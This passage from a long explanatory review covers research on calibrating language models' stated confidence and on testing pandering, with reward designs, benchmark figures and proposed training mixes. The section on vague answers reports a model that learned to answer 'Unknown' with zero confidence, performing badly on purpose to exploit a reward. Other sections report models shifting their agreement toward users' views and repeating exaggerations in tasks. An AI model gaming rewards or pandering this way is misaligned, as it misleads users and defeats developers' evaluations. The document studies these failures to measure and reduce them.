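The new reward removed most of the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. Instructing the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number helped far less, reducing its error only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 9 points even without that analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence that a model states while reasoning.

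But an assistant can be well calibrated and still give every consensus view the same lukewarm agreement, like the earlier example of one that is "84% sure" of everything. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B trained with this reward. The model's calibration error fell, but it became no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. From an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

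They trace this to how the models behave at the start of training. Three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of answers, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces. If a model gives 95% confidence nearly every time, it will almost never be rewarded for giving 60% on a hard question, even when 60% would have scored better.

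Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the share that were right and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The average is still 60%, but the different targets encourage the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The training uses equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model practises the whole scale. It also learns low confidence from its wrong answers without learning to copy their reasoning. On 16 sets of questions, this first step improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for all five reinforcement learning methods the team tried.

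### Training the number itself

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the problem of untried values in another way. A model that is about to write "Confidence: 80%" has a probability for each number from 0 to 100 that it might write there. ConfTuner calculates the Brier loss for every one of those numbers and weights it by its probability. If a model has a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "60", its loss is

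0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.055 if its answer is right, and
0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.675 if its answer is wrong.

Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the number nearest to its true chance of being right. Training requires only a record of whether each answer was right, not a correct confidence for each question.

Three small models were trained on one set of questions and tested on that set and four others. The average calibration error fell from 28 to 11 points for a Llama model, from 38 to 29 for Qwen, and from 44 to 19 for Ministral. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, the Llama model's error fell from 38 to 20 points, which is encouraging for claims where popular belief and evidence differ. Models trained to state their confidence in percentages were also better than the models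 they were compared with at giving right answers a higher label than wrong ones when they had to use "high", "medium" or "low" instead.

### Confidence in longer answers

An answer about climate change may contain several claims that deserve different levels of confidence. In *LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model adds a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. During training, a checking model compares the sentences with web pages and rates their accuracy, and a logarithmic reward is higher when the scores match those ratings. A false sentence doesn't reduce this confidence reward if the model gives it a low score.

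Before training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's confidence scores for sentences in biographies had almost no relation to the sentences' accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.01. After training, the correlation was 0.65, and the Brier score improved from 0.21 to 0.085. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards based on plain and squared distance, but the logarithmic reward worked best. Because the model writes the scores while generating its answer, the method took about a twentieth as long as one that checks many resampled answers.

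In a single reply about global warming, such a model might mark "Human activity has warmed the climate" with a 10 and "This has increased drought in some regions" with an 8, endorsing the first claim more strongly than the second.

Some questions have several possible answers, and a single confidence figure doesn't show how the rest of the probability is divided. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list a few answers with a confidence for each. An assistant could tell the tenant that an ordinary rent cap has a 70% chance of reducing supply, a 20% chance of making no difference and a 10% chance of increasing it. That is more informative than "90% sure that it doesn't improve supply". On a set of medical cases, models trained to list three diagnoses included more of the correct ones, but their first diagnosis was right in 43% of cases, compared with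 55% for a model trained to give one.

### When a vague answer earns more

Adding two sensible rewards can produce a bad one. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for rewards that a model can exploit by answering badly on purpose.

Suppose a developer who worries about overconfidence doubles the weight on the Brier score. If a model has a chance *p* of being right and states *p* as its confidence, its average reward is now *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 0.5. A useless answer given with 0% confidence gets zero, so the model does better on hard questions by not trying. With the original weight, the average reward for an honest attempt is *p*², which is never negative.

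A three-billion-parameter model exploited the loophole. On the hardest questions with missing paragraphs, it got 21% right when Tan and colleagues rewarded only right answers, 20% with the original Brier reward, and 10% when they doubled the Brier penalty. With the doubled penalty, it got almost no right answers on one collection of mathematics problems. When they used the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on every set. In some of these runs, the model learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

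An assistant trained this way would become evasive about the consensus views where users most need help. Nobody would have intended this, and the evasiveness would look like modesty.

Tan and colleagues also describe a way to penalize overconfidence more heavily without rewarding a model for understating what it knows. Their rewards are still highest when the model gives its best answer and its true confidence, but they penalize errors in one direction more than errors in the other. One of them gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, so a wrong answer loses 3.6 if stated at 99% confidence and 1.4 if stated at 90%. A model that could judge its own accuracy perfectly would state the same confidence under all of these rewards. Real models can't, and in most of the experiments, stricter penalties for overconfidence reduced it. A developer can use these rewards to choose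 whether an imperfect assistant should err towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

All of these rewards treat the answer key as correct. Tan and colleagues warn that marking mistakes can carry over into a model's confidence. If a key is wrong at random 10% of the time, a model that is right 99% of the time will appear to be right 89% of the time and will learn to report 89% confidence, which is needlessly low. If the key instead repeats experts' mistakes, the model learns to be confident about them.

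### From numbers to words

A developer with a reliable confidence score still needs to express it in words. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) do this in two stages. In the first, they train a model to give each sentence a number that matches the model's internal confidence, estimated by resampling. The model also predicts how well its numbers will match, and training gives extra weight to good answers for which that prediction was accurate. They report that this extra step improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning.

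In the second stage, another model replaces each number with a suitable hedge. Because this stage is separate, a developer can adapt the wording to a farmer or a climate scientist without repeating the expensive training. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also adjusts wording after training. It uses a list that gives each hedge a distribution of confidence levels instead of a single value, which suits phrases that people interpret very differently, such as "realistic possibility". Such lists should be based on how readers of the language concerned interpret each hedge.

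With consensus views, this kind of training would reward a model for sounding certain when it has memorized the experts' verdict. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues partly guard against this by also rewarding accuracy and calibration against facts, but that again requires someone to know the facts.

### What to use when there is no answer key

The training experiments used trivia, mathematics, encyclopaedic facts and medical cases, all with answers that someone could mark right or wrong. There is no answer key for the effect of rent control or for the drought finding. The nearest substitute is expert opinion, but that is what the assistant is supposed to be weighing.

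The choice of substitute for the truth determines what the model learns, because training on the Brier score moves its stated confidence towards the average label. If 80 of 100 similar claims are labelled "true", the model scores best by stating 80% confidence in each, whatever the labeller meant by "true".

Expert confidence ratings, such as the IPCC ratings in ClimateX, are the easiest labels to collect. But a model trained on them learns to predict how confident the panel is. This is a form of mirroring, because the model would copy the panel's confidence with no way to detect when it was too high or too low. The ratings also aren't probabilities, so a developer who enters "medium confidence" as 0.5 or 0.8 has invented that number. The ratings are good labels for teaching a model to answer "How sure is the IPCC?", which models without web search still answer poorly.

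The share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is right, though it may look like one. In the New York poll about freezing rents, 78% of the economists who answered disagreed that a freeze would help. A model trained on that poll would learn to say 78%, but the right credence could be much higher or lower. If a hundred experts judged independently and each was right 60% of the time, even a 60–40 split would favour the majority by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, so a model that said 60% would be much too doubtful. If 97 of the hundred agreed only because they shared a few weak lines of evidence, a model that said 97% could be much too sure.

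Claims that later evidence settled make better training examples, because their labels record what happened rather than what people thought. A developer could describe the unit distance conjecture as mathematicians saw it in April 2026, ask the model how likely it was to be true, and mark the answer against the disproof in May. The model must not have read about the outcome, so the developer can only use claims settled after its training data ends, which are few and unusual. Mathematical conjectures, drug trials and attempts to repeat an experiment produce clear results within a few years, while questions about rent control may stay open for decades. In many fields, the people who declare a question settled belong to the group that held the consensus. If they still share a mistake, the consensus would be marked correct, which makes consensus views look more reliable than they are.

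Training a model on too many overturned consensus views will make it underconfident in consensus. Developers may be drawn to these examples because they are memorable and show the model that experts can be wrong. Suppose later evidence overturns 50 of 1,000 consensus views in some field and supports the other 950. A developer who trains on all 50 failures and only 50 of the successes will teach the model to express 50% confidence in views that hold up 95% of the time. The model would then respond to well-supported findings with "experts have been wrong before", which is true of every field and doesn't help the user judge the particular claim. To correct this, the developer can count each success 19 times, since each stands for 19 in the full set. This requires knowing how many consensus views there were to begin with, and lists of famous reversals don't include that number.

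Fact-checking models can label millions of sentences cheaply, but their labels reflect the faults of their sources. LoVEC's checker relied partly on the top ten Google results for a topic. For a sentence about vaccines and autism, the results could now include the CDC's rewritten page, which might change the label even though the evidence hasn't changed.

### A possible training mix

No single kind of label is enough, but mixing them could limit the damage each one does. The mix below is an untested proposal for 1,000 examples. The proportions matter more than the total, which a developer would probably need to increase.

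| Examples | Material | What the model has to produce | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Claims most experts accepted, settled after the model's training data ends, with reversals at their natural rate | A credence, scored against the outcome | Learning how often agreement of various kinds holds up |
| 300 | Invented fields in which a program decides the truth, generates the studies and simulates the experts | A credence, scored against the truth | Weighing evidence instead of counting heads |
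| 150 | Published findings with an official confidence rating | A report of what the body concluded and how sure it was | Keeping reports apart from endorsement |
| 100 | Claims with overwhelming evidence of several kinds, such as human-caused warming | A plain answer with the main evidence | Preventing needless doubt |
| 50 | Moral and political questions, including whether slavery is wrong | A reasoned answer without a probability | Keeping values out of the scoring |

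The invented fields address the largest gap, the shortage of consensus views with known answers. A program could specify that a fictional drug works, generate a few unreliable studies of it, and have a hundred simulated experts read them. In the next case, the experts might have many reliable studies. Both panels could agree by 97 to 3, but the first consensus would deserve much less confidence than the second. A model will lose points if it always backs the majority with full confidence in the first kind of case or always hedges in the second. The model may treat these cases as puzzles and learn nothing it can use on real questions, so the invented cases shouldn't outnumber the real claims.

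The 100 near-certain claims are included because outcomes can't train the model to distinguish between very high levels of confidence. Even if all 400 settled claims had held up, this would only show that the failure rate for such claims was probably below about 0.75%, which isn't precise enough to tell a claim that deserves 99.5% confidence from one that deserves 99.99%. Somebody has to choose the near-certain claims by judgement, which introduces a small amount of deliberate mirroring. To limit it, the developer could include only claims supported by several kinds of evidence that are unlikely to share a flaw, and publish the list so that outsiders can object.

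For the examples with a known outcome, the developer could begin with Wang and colleagues' practice across the whole scale, then use the reward from Damani and colleagues with the Brier term at its original weight. For the other examples, the model would need written answers to learn from. The developer would turn the numbers into words only after this training, choosing phrases based on data about how readers interpret them. Human or AI judges could then check whether the training had worked by inferring a credence from the finished answers.

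The training may not carry over to the questions people ask. Even after successful training, Damani and colleagues' model had an average calibration error of 21 points on unfamiliar kinds of question. That error could turn an 80% credence in the drought finding into 60% or near-certainty. The settled claims should therefore come, where possible, from subjects users ask about, such as economics, health and climate, even though such claims are easier to find in mathematics.

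## Testing whether agreement is graded correctly

An assistant can learn to assign a probability of 80% to the drought finding and still tell the farmer, "Yes, it has." A developer therefore has to test the sentences that users read, which requires translating their wording into probabilities.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses an imaginary bet to measure the credence an answer expresses. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if rent control doesn't improve the supply of rental homes, and nothing if it does. A judge reads the assistant's answer and estimates what ticket price would seem fair to someone who sincerely gave that answer and cared only about average winnings. If the judge settles on 75 cents for "Probably not", the answer's expressed credence is 0.75.

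The bet helps to separate confidence from advice. An assistant might urge the farmer to pay for irrigation because a dry year would ruin her, so a judge can infer little from that advice about how likely the assistant thinks the drought finding is to be true. Botas and colleagues ask judges to allow for this, to set aside their own opinion of the claim, and to notice when an answer lacks caveats that a less confident speaker would have added. Two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, judge each answer separately. The researchers average the two estimates if they are within 0.2 of each other and otherwise drop the answer.

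### How far an answer moves towards the user

Botas and colleagues built this method to measure pandering. An assistant panders when its support for a factual claim shifts with what the user seems to believe, even though the user has offered no new evidence. Judges estimate the user's apparent belief from the prompt, also as a number from 0 to 1.

The researchers compare the two numbers in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance is 0 on this scale, 90% is about 2.2 and 10% is about −2.2. The step from 95% to 99% is eight times as large as the step from 50% to 55%, which suits the purpose, because it cuts the chance of error to a fifth. For each claim, they fit the line

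log-odds of the answer = *α* + *β* × log-odds of the user's belief.

Here *α* is the assistant's answer when the user is neutral, and *β* is how much that answer shifts with the user's belief. The Pander Score is the average *β* across all claims, multiplied by 100. Suppose an assistant with a score of 20 sounds 90% sure of the rent-control claim when a neutral tenant asks. It will sound about 87% sure to a tenant who seems to give the claim a 20% chance, and 92% sure to one who seems to give it an 80% chance. With a score of 70, those figures would be 77% and 96%.

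The test uses 349 claims on seven subjects, including nutrition, history, politics and the paranormal. Two language models wrote 11,172 prompts about them, in which the user was sceptical, neutral or convinced. Botas and colleagues screened out prompts that contained substantive new evidence, because an assistant should change its answer in response to such evidence. They also excluded prompts where the truth hardly matters, such as a request for talking points in a debate. They wanted to keep prompts from users like a doctor who wrongly assumes that a patient's symptoms are harmless and asks for a report recommending discharge.

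They tested 18 models in August 2026. The table shows one leading model from each of the eight developers.

| Model | Score in conversation | Score when the user sets a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Inkling | 18 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models pandered more when the user gave them a task. An assistant that tells the tenant plainly that rent control is unlikely to add homes may still write her a leaflet promising that it will. It can avoid this without refusing the task. When a user asked for signs that included an exaggerated health claim, Claude Fable 5 corrected the figure and wrote the signs, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggeration.

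An overall score near zero can result from errors in opposite directions that cancel out. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 leaned slightly away from the user's apparent view on contested social science (a score of −8) and toward it on moral claims (+17). Most models moved furthest on moral claims, with Gemini 3.7 Flash at 39 and Grok 4.6 at 37. A developer who cares about rent control should therefore check the social science score as well as the total.

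The judges passed several checks. When they scored the same answers against a claim and against its negation, the two credences should have added up to 1, and their sum was off by 0.029 on average. They also scored answers against 20 sets of nested claims, such as AI reaching some milestone by 2027 or by 2030, where the stricter claim should never get the higher credence. The median credences followed this rule in all 20 sets, and those for individual answers did about 95% of the time. The researchers also asked people to infer credences from 200 answers, though more than half of the ratings came from people who failed an attention check. On the 147 answers with enough careful ratings, the judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the median human rating, and they predicted the other raters' consensus better than a single person did. However, they differed from the median human rating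 by about 15 points on average, which is accurate enough to detect a drop from 90% to 60% but not to tell 95% from 99%.

### Comparing answers with the evidence

An assistant that replied "That seems to be right" to every question would get a Pander Score of 0, and so would one that stated every consensus view as certain, because neither responds to the user's stance. Botas and colleagues point out that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well on their test. The score measures whether an answer changes when it shouldn't, but not whether it was too confident or too muted to begin with.

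A second test can show that by varying the strength of the evidence instead of the user's belief. The developer collects claims that warrant credences of 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99, asks the assistant about each in neutral words, and has judges infer the credence each answer expresses. The developer then fits a line to the expressed log-odds against the warranted log-odds. If the assistant's agreement is graded to the evidence, the slope is close to 1.

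| Assistant | Expressed credence for claims that warrant 60%, 80%, 95% and 99% | Slope | Average gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded endorsement | 60%, 80%, 95%, 99% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Nearly uniform lukewarm agreement | 65%, 70%, 72%, 75% | 0.11 | −1.46 |
| Mirroring | 97% for all | 0 | +1.14 |
| The same middling answer to everything | 91% for all | 0 | about 0 |
| Graded endorsement with a hedge added to every answer | 27%, 50%, 83%, 96% | 1.00 | −1.39 |

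The lukewarm assistant in the second row sounds only slightly surer of better-supported claims. From the weakest claim to the strongest, the warranted log-odds rise by 4.19 and the assistant's rise by 0.48, about a ninth as much.

The lukewarm assistant's slope of 0.11 is so close to the mirroring assistant's slope of 0 that a small test could not distinguish them, although their users would hear very different answers. The average gap, which is the average expressed log-odds minus the average warranted log-odds, does distinguish them. On average, the lukewarm assistant's odds are about a quarter of what the evidence supports, while the mirroring assistant's are about three times what it supports.

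The average gap isn't enough by itself either. The assistant in the fourth row has almost no gap because it is overconfident about weak claims and underconfident about strong ones, and the errors nearly cancel. In the last row, the added hedges always divide the odds by four, so the slope stays at 1 and the hedging shows up only in the gap.

The closest study to this test so far is by Lacombe and colleagues, who had models guess the IPCC's confidence in statements from its reports, on a scale from 0 for low to 3 for very high. The slope of the models' guesses against the panel's ratings ranged from 0.049 for a small Gemma model to 0.360 for Mixtral-8x22B. Although Mixtral had the best slope, it overestimated the panel's confidence by 0.418 of a level on average, one of the largest errors in the study. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model had almost no average error but matched only 41.1%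 of the labels. The models only chose labels, and an assistant that chooses the right label may still express too much or too little confidence when it writes a sentence.

The four claims about warming, drought, rent control and slavery are far too few to estimate the slope reliably. If expressed log-odds typically differ from the line by 1, the slope is uncertain by about ±0.6 with one claim at each level and about ±0.1 with forty. The slavery claim doesn't belong on the line, so a developer can just check that the answer starts with a plain "yes", whoever is asking.

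### Where the warranted credences could come from

The invented fields suggested for training are also the only source of exact figures for testing. If their studies are independent, each is right 60% of the time, and they all agree, then one study warrants 60% credence, three warrant 77%, seven warrant 94% and eleven warrant 99%. If the simulated experts split the same way in all four cases, an assistant that only counts experts will express the same confidence in each and get a slope of 0.

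For real claims, a developer could again take questions that later evidence has settled, group claims that had similar support, and count how many turned out to be true. If 80 of 100 did, the claims in that group warranted a credence of about 80%, give or take 8 points. As in training, outcomes are too coarse a guide for claims that are nearly certain.

Specialists can also write down their own credences, preferably before they discuss the claims. This is the most practical way to get credences for claims about rent control or drought.

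Official evidence grades are plentiful, but they rank claims by strength of evidence rather than giving the probability that each is true. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, sorted 20,611 medical claims into four grades of evidence and asked 22 openly available models to state the grades. Their answers were no better than chance. A simple statistical model trained on their internal activity did 25 to 27 percentage points better, mostly by using the claims' wording. Nearly 400 of the claims describe practices that seemed well supported until a trial overturned them. An assistant that firmly endorsed such a practice before the trial would have been wrong, but its level of agreement would have fit the evidence at the time. The test should therefore use the evidence available when the assistant answered.

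Errors in the warranted credences distort the slope in different ways. Random errors flatten it. If the specialists' figures are typically off by 1 in log-odds, enough to turn 80% into 60% or 92%, the slope shrinks by the factor

2.53 ÷ (2.53 + 1) ≈ 0.72,

where 2.53 is the variance of the true log-odds at the four levels and 1 is the variance of the errors. A perfectly graded assistant would then score 0.72 and look too timid about strong claims and too bold about weak ones. A developer can correct for this by having a second panel rate the same claims independently. If the panels' errors are unrelated and similar in size, the correlation between their ratings estimates the factor, and dividing the slope by it undoes the flattening.

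Labeling errors distort the slope more when claims are nearly certain. If the claims marked 99% actually warrant 99.9%, an assistant that expresses the right confidence in every claim will have a slope of 1.52, even though the labels are off by less than one percentage point. Judges also can't reliably tell 99% from 99.9% in ordinary prose. It would be sensible to calculate the slope with and without the near-certain claims, and to check separately that the assistant states those claims plainly.

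The hardest errors to detect are those the assistant shares with the specialists. If economists are all somewhat overconfident about rent control, and the assistant has learned to copy their confidence, its answers will match the labels and it will get a slope of 1. Only the invented fields and the settled questions can reveal the shared error.

### When the judge already knows the answer

Judges can also distort the slope. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) asked 94 people and ten language models to put a number on the speaker's confidence in sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today." Seven of the models interpreted the phrases much as people did. But when the statements were recognisably true or false, the models' estimates shifted towards their own knowledge far more than people's did.

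Belem and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages in which scientists called a conclusion "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that climate change is human-caused, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism.

A judge with this habit would read "that seems to be right" as 95% when the subject is warming and as 70% when the subject is drought. A uniformly lukewarm assistant would then appear to grade its agreement, even though the differences came from the judge. The bias matters less for the Pander Score, which compares answers about the same claim, so *α* absorbs any constant error in the judge's readings for that claim. The check with negations would miss the bias, because a judge that ignored the answer and reported its own opinion could give 0.95 to a claim and 0.05 to its negation, which add up to 1.

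Belem and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer judges may be better at interpreting a hedge without drawing on their own knowledge of the claim. A developer can test this by attaching the same hedge to well-supported and poorly supported claims and checking whether the judge's estimate of the confidence conveyed changes. The developer can also keep the hedge but replace a claim about the climate, for example, with one that nobody can check, as in "It's very likely that her boss has two pets." *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses such sentences to measure how much confidence each hedge conveys. However, this method removes the evidence in the answer, which also affects how confident the answer sounds.

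A developer should also count the answers discarded because the judges' scores differ by more than 0.2. Readers are most likely to disagree about vague answers, so this rule could remove the ones that a test of lukewarm agreement needs to catch.

### Adding pressure

Users often push back, so a developer should repeat the slope test with users who doubt each claim and users who are sure of it. The slope and the average gap should barely change.

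Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, tried something similar with 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessments. Experts rate their confidence in each finding in these assessments as low, medium, high or very high. The researchers asked 19 openly available models, each with at most 32 billion parameters, to name the experts' confidence level. In some prompts, the user insisted on a level far from the right one, sometimes adding that several researchers had said so. The study also varied how much of the assessment the model could read. The table gives the share of right answers for three of the models.

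| What the model saw | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only, no pressure | 52.9% | 50.5% | 31.8% |
| Claim only, user cites researchers | 4.3% | 7.4% | 28.3% |
| The same pressure, with the evidence | 38.1% | 26.6% | 24.0% |
| The same pressure, with the evidence and research gaps | 35.8% | 29.2% | 19.4% |
| The same pressure, with all of this and the experts' account of their confidence | 58.6% | 56.5% | 49.6% |

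The last row is the most worrying. The models had text that explained how confident the experts were, but in more than 40% of cases they misread it or the user talked them out of it.

The pressure was more effective on Llama and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model when they saw a description of the research gaps. An honest list of what scientists don't know may give a doubtful user more to argue with. Koneru and colleagues found that accuracy recovered when the models also saw the experts' overall judgement. This is a reason for an assistant to state its overall confidence whenever it mentions gaps in the evidence.

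Even without pressure, all three models scored lower than a model that always answered "high" would have, because the experts gave that rating to 53.9% of the claims. The smallest Gemma model scored 54.2% both with and without pressure from cited researchers, but a model could get such a steady score by giving nearly every claim the same rating.

*AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) gave seven models 2,000 true statements, once with a user who said "I know that this statement is factually correct" and once with a user who said it was incorrect. Compared with a neutral user, accuracy for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose by more than 35% with the first user and fell by nearly 30% with the second. Its calibration error was about 68 percentage points higher when the user was wrong than when the user was right. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the difference was about 15 points.

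Confidence did predict which answers a model would keep. With a neutral user, o3-mini was about 89% sure of the facts it later stuck to and 71% sure of those it gave up. But every statement in the test was true, so a model that accepted everything, whatever the user said, would get full marks. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer models' low conversational scores on the Pander Score suggest that the best assistants have become much steadier.

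How a test measures confidence can reverse its result. In *Not One Belief* (2026), after a user tried to persuade a model to change its answers, the calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while the error of a measure based on the probability of its answers rose from 0.23 to 0.41. The fall was no real improvement, because the model's accuracy dropped from 59% to 44% and its stated confidence dropped from 28% to 10%, which was still far too low. Neither measure captures how confident the model would seem to a user reading an ordinary reply, so a pressure test needs to judge the reply as well.

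An assistant that never changed its confidence would pass all of these tests, so they need a counterpart in which the user brings real evidence. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of a claim in an invented field, and the user describes a new study that favours the opposite view by three to one. The assistant should now sound about 75% sure. Still sounding 90% sure would mean it had ignored the evidence, while dropping to 40% would mean it had deferred too much to the user.

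### Auditing models against their developers' rules

Some audits check whether models follow their developers' published rules, which cover much more than confidence. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google documents and had GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each one, keeping 20 per statement. A judge model then decided whether each answer complied. They argued that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when another copy of that model is the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's Model Spec 74% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash with a set of Google's rules 64% of the time.

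The comparison between companies is weak because the rules and judges differ. Ahmed and colleagues found that Gemini judged relatively leniently and GPT-4.1 relatively harshly. Loosely worded rules also led judges to fail answers that followed the spirit of the rules.

OpenAI published its own audit in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which uses 596 prompts to cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each prompt comes with a short note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the totals too seriously, since they aren't weighted by importance or by how often such questions come up. They also expected some improvement simply because the rules had changed since OpenAI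 trained the older models.

Such an audit has fewer than three prompts per clause, so it can't show whether confidence rises with the evidence. It also grades one answer at a time. "That seems to be right" might pass as a reply about drought, and a lenient grader might accept it about warming too. The fault becomes obvious only when someone reads the two replies side by side. A developer could add paired prompts and fail the assistant unless its answer on warming is clearly firmer than its answer on drought. Guo and Wolfe test their notes on sample answers people have already marked as good or bad, and a developer could do the same for the pairs.

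Audits that check one clause at a time can also miss conflicts between clauses. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) attributes a large share of failures to trade-offs between principles rather than breaches of a single one. Rent control involves such a conflict, because an assistant has to be honest about the evidence on supply without campaigning against the policy. A test that covers only supply, or only what a city should do, won't show how the assistant answers a tenant who asks about both at once.

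### Ways to pass and still fail

| Failure | What the assistant can still pass | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| It adds a hedge to every answer | The Pander Score, pressure tests and possibly the slope | Its average gap is negative, and it hedges on human-caused warming |
| It gives every claim the same confidence | The Pander Score, and the average gap if the level is right | Its slope is close to 0 |
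| Its confidence depends on a claim's political colour | The slope and the average gap | Its gap differs between claims that the left likes and claims that the right likes |
| Users misread words that the judges read correctly | Every test with model judges | People infer a different credence from the one the judges infer |
| It corrects errors in conversation but repeats them in tasks | Any test made up of questions | It leaves false claims in leaflets and reports |
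| It ignores evidence as well as opinion | The Pander Score and pressure tests | Its answer doesn't move when the user brings a good study |

Political bias is easy to miss because opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose an assistant discusses claims that all warrant 90% confidence, but sounds 96% sure of those that please the left and 75% sure of those that please the right. It has roughly tripled the odds for one side and cut them to a third for the other, so its average gap, measured in log odds, is about zero. To catch this, a developer needs claims from both sides at every level of support, and must calculate each side's gap separately. Comparing warming with rent control wouldn't show bias, because the evidence for warming is much stronger and the assistant should sound surer of it.

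The user's politics may matter too. *AI Pandering*, a 2026 preprint that tested ChatGPT and repeated the analysis with Grok, reports that pandering appeared early in the conversation and was strongest when the simulated user held extreme political views. A developer should therefore test the same question with simulated users who have different politics, and continue each conversation for more than one turn, which the Pander Score doesn't yet do.

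Human readers are needed to detect misread words, because a model judge may interpret a phrase as the assistant does rather than as users do. Petridis and colleagues found that models attach a higher probability than people do to negative phrases such as "unlikely", so readers will tend to underestimate the probability being expressed. A patient told that side effects are unlikely may be too reassured, and one told that recovery is unlikely may be too alarmed. A developer could ask a few hundred people to estimate the assistant's credences from a sample of its answers, and change the phrases for which their estimates consistently differ from the model judges' estimates.

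Any of these tests also becomes less informative once developers train on it. An assistant could learn to sound 80% sure whenever a question resembles the test's 80% claims, without getting better at weighing evidence. Botas and colleagues say their score isn't meant as a training target. They plan to replace the public claims regularly, and they keep another set unpublished. For the slope test, a developer could generate new invented fields for every round, so that memorising the old answers wouldn't help an assistant.
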